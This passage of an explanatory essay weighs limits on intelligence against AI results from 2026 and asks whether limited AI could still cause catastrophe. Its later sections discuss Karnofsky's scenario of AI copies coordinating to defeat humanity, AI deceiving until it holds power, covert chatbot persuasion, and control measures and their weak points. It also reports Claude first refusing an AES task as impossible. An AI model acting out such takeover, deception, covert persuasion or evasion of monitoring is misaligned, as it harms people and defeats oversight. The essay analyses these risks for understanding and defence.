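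Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could stall well below the first of these, and that different explosions could end at different levels. People who write about the subject often assume that an explosion would continue to that limit, and picture a perfectly rational mind that knows nearly everything. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may level off on tasks where it can't.

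Early measurements would not reveal the height of the ceiling. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate is

k · (1 − A/K)

where A is the present level, K the ceiling and k the growth rate if there were no ceiling. With a ceiling 100 times as high as the present level, growth today would be only 1 per cent slower than with no ceiling at all, and nobody could measure so small a difference in AI progress. Once ability reached half the ceiling, growth would have slowed by half.

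Even a low limit on intelligence could be far above the human level. Nothing in Ord's list implies that the human level is special, and machines passed it long ago in chess and Go. The list is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion must produce a nearly perfect mind, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about a system that is merely much better than we are.

### Ageing, brains and the climate

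The six limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful mind, but we can conclude much less from them about the three feats that Genewein and colleagues left open.

No physical law fixes the human lifespan at its present length, and bowhead whales, also mammals, can probably live for more than 200 years. Nobody can predict which of a person's cells will turn cancerous, but medicine can often measure and correct instead of predicting, as an insulin pump does with blood sugar every few minutes. Worst-case complexity matters little because patients don't need the best possible treatment. Real time is the limit that clearly applies to ageing. It affects how soon anyone could prove that a cure works, but whether a cure exists depends on biology.

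Simulating a human brain could mean predicting what a particular person will do or building a system that thinks like a person. If brains are chaotic, predicting what someone will do next year is probably impossible. A system that thought like a person would not need to make such predictions, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms for a date it cannot forecast. Heninger and Johnson suspect that even building such a system could be extremely hard, because single neurons can behave chaotically and a simple model of each one may leave out something essential.

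The climate of 1750 could in principle be restored, but not all of its wildlife. The air contains over a trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did in 1750, and separating that much would take at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, slightly less energy than the world uses in a year. The actual requirement would be far higher, because real machines need many times the minimum and the oceans would release more of the gas as the level in the air fell. Some extinct species left no DNA behind, so they can no more be recovered than the lost plays of Sophocles.

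## What AI has achieved in digital, social and physical work

If materials, experiments and other people's cooperation limit what a mind can do, AI should achieve most where it needs them least. A mathematical proof requires little besides computers. A forecast requires facts about the world, an argument requires a listener, and a laboratory procedure requires manual work, living cells and weeks of waiting. Results from 2026 cover all four kinds of work and only partly fit this prediction.

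### Four days on a ninety-year-old problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin as it speeds up.

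About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They all ran on an unreleased model and could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems during the run. An agent-hour is also very different from a person-hour. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 150,000 tokens (more than 110,000 words) per agent-hour. A person who wrote a thousand words an hour would need 50,000 working years to produce as much text. But mathematicians don't write down most of their thinking, and many of the agents' words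 must have gone into failed attempts or into repeating each other. The effort could equal far more or far less than 440 years of human work, depending on whether one counts hours, words or useful ideas.

Nobody knows whether the job needed so many agents, or how much the extra ones sped it up, because no smaller group was run on the same problem. Fewer than 100 of the agents had already solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours. It involved the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

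People also steered the work. They chose the problem, told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a proof that they don't, and passed the best ideas between groups. They also gave the agents working on Navier–Stokes the solution to the Euler problem once it was found. The agents could draw on earlier mathematics too. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had noticed that an often overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make them break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that approach, with help from Anthropic's models, to prove in August that a version of the Euler equations breaks down. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of their work. OpenAI denies having seen any of that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's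 use of OpenAI products helped to improve its models.

The proof is strong evidence against the claim that adding minds achieves little. It needed no new experiment, only thinking that no one had done in 90 years. But it still took resources. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", more than the million-dollar prize for solving the problem.

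### Finding a weakness and checking it

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

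Earlier research had shown that anyone who found a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack it, but not whether finding one was feasible. Of the two copies of Claude that investigated, one dismissed the idea too early and the other worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the finding, though one of HAWK's designers works there.

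Claude also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one, but it still needs far too much data to be practical. Claude refused to try at first because, it said, nobody could improve on so much earlier work. It found the new idea after a researcher repeatedly urged it to look for something hard. Expertium would recognise Claude's mistake of declaring a task impossible because it could not yet see how to do it.

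Finding the AES attack took a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. If checking takes four weeks out of five, making the discovery instant would speed up the whole project by only a quarter. Checking can therefore be a bottleneck even in purely intellectual work, but how much it slows a project depends on the problem. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key, whereas the AES attack would take too much computation to run. For Navier–Stokes, an AI took less than a day to prepare the proof for a computer to check.

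*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that in mathematics and parts of computer science, the whole cycle of guessing, testing and deciding can take place inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that such fields will therefore speed up first, and that others will follow only as fast as researchers find cheaper ways to check results.

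### Level with professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The systems, called bots, are usually language models inside a program that makes them search for information before they answer. In the spring 2026 round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots.

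Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each round. Zero would be a tie.

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weak forecasts dragged down the good ones.

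Forecasting bots may have stopped near the human level because no forecaster can do much better, or they may be on their way past it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that bots would stop there. They think that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the best anyone can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander quotes this prediction and says he has never found a decisive answer to it. He calls it a great test case, since an AI that stalled at the level of the best forecasters might also stall at the level of the best researchers. He thinks it should be clear within about two years whether the prediction is right.

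It may take longer, because a test like this can hardly tell an excellent forecaster from a perfect one. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance is p and the forecast is q, the average error is

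p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A bot could be clearly better than any human forecaster and still appear to tie, because chance can hide the difference over a small number of questions. If events have a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster who says 70 per cent has an average squared error of 0.21, all of it due to chance, while someone who says 60 per cent has an average of 0.22. The perfect forecaster would need to answer about 340 such questions before their lead was twice the usual size of random variation. Metaculus gave its professionals 99 questions in the spring.

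The formula also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. If the professionals are usually within ten percentage points of the real chance, even a perfect forecaster could remove only a small part of their error. Chaos makes some of that error unavoidable, as in weather forecasting.

Other comparisons also put the best bots close to the best people. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with top forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. He was working with a company that makes one of those systems. AI systems went on to finish first and second. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters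 on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the leading systems may partly be copying betting market prices, which already reflect other people's forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable wherever a bot can see those prices.

AI that matches the best people can matter even if it can never surpass them. Alexander asked one AI system whether the number of colds would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and put the chance at 7 per cent, at a cost of $8. A human expert said 5 to 10 per cent. Alexander estimated that a team of human experts would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

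He also met someone whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. That person did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Better forecasts could no longer earn as much, because too few people were willing to bet against them.

### Winning an argument and getting a hearing

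Kapoor and Narayanan made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. But human persuaders were further from the limit than human forecasters, at least when the listener has less at stake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes.

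The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Some debaters returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
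|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the average for AI. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

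The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true. The slowed AI made about 12 per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. Someone who separates speed from intelligence, as Chalmers does, could say that the AI won without being better at choosing arguments. The AI may also have little to gain from more speed, since most people need over a minute to read 294 words.

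When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about a topic that someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied an AI that had to wait for a chance to bring up its topic. They built a chatbot, let people use it for everyday tasks for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone),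 but only in passing and when the conversation offered a natural opportunity. Another version was an ordinary assistant, and some of its users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which would shift a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which would shift the same vote by about 21 percentage points.

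After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to talk about, which raised the share to 60 per cent. But low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. If covert argument did nothing to the people who never saw it, its effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. To stay hidden, the chatbot could raise the subject at most once in a session, so it could not pile up claims, which is what makes AI persuasive.

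One percentage point could still decide a close vote if a popular chatbot changed the views of millions of users. The study can't show whether this would happen, because the margin of error on that figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them.

So AI surpassed the best people at persuasion, which depends entirely on another person. A simple version of the bottleneck view would not predict this. In ordinary use, AI lacked a listener's attention, which being more persuasive does not by itself provide.

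### Beginners in a laboratory

AI helped much less when people had to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2025 that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of the time, with their safety filters turned off. All participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human help.

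Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. People with AI did better on smaller measures. Of those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and the AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source.

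This result is weaker support for the bottleneck view than it first appears, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked in the time available. They lacked skill more than materials. Some of that skill was manual and hard to convey in writing, which may be why they liked videos. The models also often gave people the wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong chemicals. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, and today's models are much better than those of mid-2025. The result therefore reflects the weaknesses of particular AI systems as well as the limits of advice.

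### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Professional scientists already have the skills those beginners lacked. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found in a survey of 637 researchers in the US and the UK that nearly half use AI every day and that it saves them almost seven hours a week on average, by their own estimate. They spend most of that time on more research. Someone who now does 40 hours' worth of work in 33 hours works about 20 per cent faster. This is a large gain for such a new tool, but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects from a far more capable system.

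About 41 per cent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. We would expect this from Amdahl's law if AI speeds up thinking but not experiments. It also suggests that AI has so far done more to multiply hypotheses than to pick out the right ones, since better choices would leave fewer hypotheses worth testing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that more than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing.

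AI can sometimes pick out the right hypothesis. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread their resistance, and found that they borrow tails from viruses to enter new hosts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how Penadés gave the problem to the company's AI system Co-Scientist before publishing the answer. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations, with the correct one ranked first. Having this explanation at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it, and we can't tell from one success how often the top suggestion is right.

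Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that in drug research, an AI system called Robin did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours and proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The lung drug rentosertib has gone further and been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, people who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while people on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Designing the drug faster would not have shortened the twelve weeks that patients had to take it before researchers could measure the result.

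Robots can remove some of the delay by making samples faster. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab ran for 17 days with little human help, and its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 compounds they were aiming for. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, and people argued for months about what the samples were.

Some of these bottlenecks may be temporary. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not *yet* do well still hold back discovery. If he is right, better models and robots will shorten part of the backlog. Kelly's argument applies to the part spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. No survey so far separates these two parts.

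### Output per hour

US output per hour outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is close to the average since the Second World War and near the bottom of the range for the past two years. If AI were already removing the main limits on production, output per hour across the economy should have risen much more.

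Sceptics can fairly say that the figure shows no sign of a transformation, but it is weak evidence about the future. If AI saved every American worker 5 per cent of their time and they used it to produce more, output per hour would rise by about 5 per cent. Spread over five years, that is 1 per cent a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

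New technologies have also taken a long time to affect production. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw most of the benefit in the 1920s, after their owners replaced the single central engine with a small electric motor on each machine. Firms that adopt AI now have to reorganise their work and train their staff, which takes hours that produce nothing at first. Spending on AI hardware also complicates the figure, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not anyone uses it well.

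Some of the most striking achievements barely affect measured output. The Navier–Stokes proof came in the last month of that quarter, and probably affected output mainly through the large amount spent on computing. But an AI that could run a warehouse or build a house would show up in the statistics soon after firms adopted it widely. If AI systems keep improving and output per hour is still growing by about 2 per cent a year in the mid-2030s, the view that AI will transform the economy quickly will be much harder to defend.

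## Whether a system with these limits could still cause a catastrophe

An AI could be far from all-powerful and still be able to do great harm. Curing ageing requires getting a long series of things right in cells that nobody fully understands, but causing harm can require much less. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without any intelligence.

Some catastrophes also take more power to cause than others. The 1918 influenza killed well under a tenth of humanity, and nothing in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a superhuman AI could destroy the world quickly, partly because nothing else ever has. Someone can therefore believe that AI might kill millions of people without believing that it could defeat everyone.

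### An army of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky defends the more extreme claim that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument appears in the Cold Takes essay that contains his early estimate of how many AI copies could run. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and asks what would happen if, for some strange reason, people kept building ones that had human-like skills and worked together to overthrow us.

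Karnofsky's answer depends on the number of copies, which he estimates at several hundred million. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as scientists, programmers and traders do, and spend it on computers to run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a large population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, and who would worry us even though they were not physically here.

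The copies would number five to 10 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. Because they never sleep, 300 million of them would work as many hours as 1.26 billion full-time employees, about a quarter of the working-age population.

The argument needs six premises, and the limits on intelligence affect some of them much more than others.

| Premise | Limits that affect it |
|---|---|
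| AI systems can do nearly everything a person can do from a computer | Hardly any, since people already do this work |
| There are very many of them | Chips, memory, electricity and money |
| They control enough money, machines and human help | Other people's cooperation, and the time it takes to build things |
| They work together | Communication, and whoever is monitoring it |
| They are hostile to people | None, since this depends on their aims |
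| People fail to stop them in time | The speed of physical steps, for both sides |

Chaos, the speed of light and unsolvable mathematical problems hardly affect whether a system could cause a catastrophe. Generals have won wars without being able to predict the weather a month ahead. Resources matter a great deal, but an attacker does not have to start with them. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, who were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, with help from steel weapons, a smallpox epidemic and tens of thousands of local allies.

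### What one genius adds to a society

Katja Grace thinks people are wrong to assume that a machine that surpasses any individual would also surpass humanity as a whole. Much like George3d6 in his point about Planck among hunter-gatherers, she argues that an average American today can do far more than a Stone Age genius, but only by buying a small share of what a whole society has produced. Someone twice as intelligent might afford a larger share, but of the same technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

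An AI may also do good work without gaining power, if its owners keep what it earns and it cannot own property or vote. Grace adds that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, since elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but have never defeated them.

This is a good argument against expecting one brilliant machine to take over the world in a week. It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because hundreds of millions of copies are a society. Grace makes an exception for a system on that scale, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks much depends on how much mental work the systems can do in total. They probably could not take over if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. She also thinks that if AI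 did only a small part of the world's thinking for decades, people would have time to learn how to deal with its attempts to gain power.

Grace also questions the premise that AI systems would be hostile. She would like some good romance, but trying to take over the universe would be an absurdly inefficient way to find it. The same may be true of most goals, unless taking over is far easier for an AI than for a person. She also applies the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations, which pursue their own goals and can do things no individual can, yet have not ended the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or call the police. This difference is real, but it implies that the danger comes from replacing those people, not from intelligence alone.

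Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### People with AI tools

People will also have AI to help them. Grace writes that an AI artist in late 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 with an image generator. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

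*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, cites a half-serious paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The paper reasons that size is hard to define, and that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either the person or the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person, so a difference can be enormous even if nobody can define it exactly. The comparison does not show that a far more intelligent system would be dangerous, which depends on who controls it.

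Grace thinks that AI agents would keep some advantage over people with tools, mostly in short, fast tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but won't make better decisions about a mortgage, because taking out the calculator is worth the trouble for a decision that big. By this reasoning, people with tools could keep up with AI agents in science but fall behind in a fast-moving conflict.

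A more serious problem is that in Karnofsky's scenario, most of the AI systems that people turn to for help are working with the attackers. People can use AI to keep pace with AI only if some of the capable systems are trustworthy. Grace expects distrust to hold AI back, since employers who cannot check what a system will do have a reason to hire a person instead. But an employer may accept the risk if the system is much cheaper or better than the person.

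### Keeping power from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how much power AI has, and by power they mean the ability to change one's environment. Like George3d6, they credit humanity's growing power to better tools rather than better brains. They accept that AI will probably become more and more capable. The fear is that greater capability will bring AI greater power, and that people will then lose control of it. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining dangerous power.

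Narayanan and Kapoor would do this largely with ordinary engineering methods. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. Monitoring can alert people to unexpected behaviour, and automatic circuit breakers can stop a system that crosses a set threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

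Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad systems to fail early. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never get a more important job. A system could in principle behave well until it had enough power to do as it liked. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, and they regard a catastrophe caused by an AI's own aims as the most speculative risk they discuss.

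The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI gets access to important work. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back. A study also found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, which they could do without waiting for a hospital to buy and test a system.

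The group agrees that control is useful while AI is close to the human level, but expects it to fail against much more capable AI. Good passwords can protect a company against ordinary hackers, but a spy agency faces stronger enemies, so it also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

This second reply does not apply to the copies in Karnofsky's argument, because they are only as capable as people. If people adopted the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, those measures could work well against the copies. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes military AI, where a system might get dangerous power most directly. The AI Futures Project counts armed forces among the three most important adopters of AI, along with governments and AI companies, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

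### Who would give an AI resources

In a 2019 post, George3d6 doubted that anyone would give an AI the resources it needed to prove its intelligence. In a point-by-point reply, a reader predicted that people would deploy such systems before testing them properly.

People began using AI agents without waiting for proof of genius, because an agent that could run errands was useful enough. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented an assistant that had its own virtual computer and asked permission before "actions of consequence". A spokesperson told Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*, that the agent would not do high-risk tasks such as banking.

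OpenAI's Dots, which followed in September 2026, go on working while the user is away. Each has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A Dot can send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects. Dots and Meta's rival agent Muse can both access emails, logins and calendars, writes Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. At first, individual users needed a $100-a-month subscription to get a Dot. On 2 December, OpenAI offered Dots to people who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

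Cost seems to have delayed the wider release of Dots at least as much as caution did. A month earlier, OpenAI had called Dots "compute-heavy" and wanted to make them more efficient before offering them to everyone. It now has a model that does the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of its earlier top model. The company also used the time to make Dots more reliable. But if cost was the main obstacle, people will probably give agents more access as computing gets cheaper.

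They still have some control. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot noticed that its user was working through dinner, suggested two deliveries and waited for approval before ordering. Keverenge reports that Dots can read but not change anything during background research they start themselves, that users can block particular actions, and that Dots always leave password changes to the user. For business customers, OpenAI offers agents that get only the knowledge and system access a job requires, which is the principle of least privilege.

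So George3d6 was wrong to expect refusal, but Narayanan and Kapoor were right that companies would set limits. The limits may not last, because each one somewhat inconveniences users. AI also now does some of the checking. OpenAI's most advanced models review important actions by its workplace agent before they run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

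Access to one person's email and credit card is far from enough to defeat humanity. Even millions of such permissions would give agents great power only if the agents acted together.

### A million copies of one mistake

Nobody expects the roughly 11 million babies born each month to take over the world. They grow up in millions of households and develop their own aims, which often conflict. They also depend on adults for years, so parents and teachers have time to notice a dangerous child and intervene. Copies of an AI model start work immediately, and because they all come from the same training, a serious flaw in one is probably in the others too.

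Suppose each of a thousand AI systems has a 1 per cent chance of having a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, about ten systems will have one, and the chance that at least half of them do is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. If the thousand systems are copies of one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed systems is ten in both cases, but only the copies could plausibly all go wrong together. For the same reason, an AI reviewer that shares the flaw of the system it checks offers less protection than it seems to.

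A flaw shared by many computers can cause widespread harm without any hostility. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see such concentration of control as a bigger problem than AI accidents and want to prevent it.

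To take over, copies that share a flaw must also want the same outcome and work together to get it. If one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, they have the same training but opposite aims. Copies can also disagree about facts. When two copies of Claude examined the same possible weakness in HAWK, one dismissed it and the other found the attack. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did cooperate for days on the Navier–Stokes problem, but people assigned the work and carried ideas between groups. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would coordinate, and in a footnote he adds little more than that they would have many ways to communicate. He gives much less reason to think that copies with different jobs would agree on a common aim, which is harder than communicating.

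### Rivals and dependence

Different companies and governments will also have different AI systems, which might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that if AI systems side with each other against people, only their total number and resources matter. That is true, but they might not side with each other. A system built to serve one company has no obvious reason to side with a competitor's AI against its own users. However, rival models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may share some flaws.

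Rivalry among the powerful does not always protect everyone else. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, competing European states agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no Africans took part. A balance of power between AI systems would protect people only if some of the strong systems acted in people's interests.

A hostile AI would also depend on people to run the factories and power stations that supply its chips and electricity. If everyone died, its computers would soon stop. To keep running, it would need either living people to do this work or enough robots to replace them. The argument about scarce resources is most reassuring here, because suddenly killing everyone would be self-defeating until robots can run an industrial economy. But a system that did not care about its own survival could still cause a catastrophe. One that did care could try to rule people instead of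 killing them, and Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement.

### What slow steps are worth

Building machines, growing cells and moving materials take time, even if the planning takes seconds. The delay protects people only if someone notices the danger early enough for a response to work.

Suppose a dangerous project takes T months, and stopping it takes R months from the moment someone notices. If the chance of noticing is q in each month, the chance of stopping the project in time is

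1 − (1 − q)^(T − R)

as long as T is larger than R. If R is as large as T or larger, the chance is zero.

| Project takes | Response takes | Stopped in time if q is 10% | Stopped in time if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 89% | 19% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 72% | 11% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 27% | 3% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0% | 0% |

Slow steps therefore help a great deal when people are watching closely and can act quickly, but even a two-year delay does little when hardly anyone is watching. The formula's assumption that the chance of noticing is the same every month is also too optimistic, since the early stages of a harmful project may look like ordinary business. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people often go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to win. Some harm needs no slow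 physical step, as when the CrowdStrike update did its damage within hours.

People who notice a danger may also be unable to stop it. If hospitals and banks depend on an AI system, switching it off does immediate harm, so whoever has the authority to do so will want to be certain of the danger first. Defenders also have to wait for physical processes, such as testing and making a vaccine.

They may also disagree about whether to act. The AI Futures Project recalls a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, when the new coronavirus had been spreading for more than two months. Cowen described one group who saw the growth in cases and expected a disaster, and another who thought the world rarely changes so fast. He leaned towards the first group, but wrote that he still did not know which was wiser. Eight days later, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.
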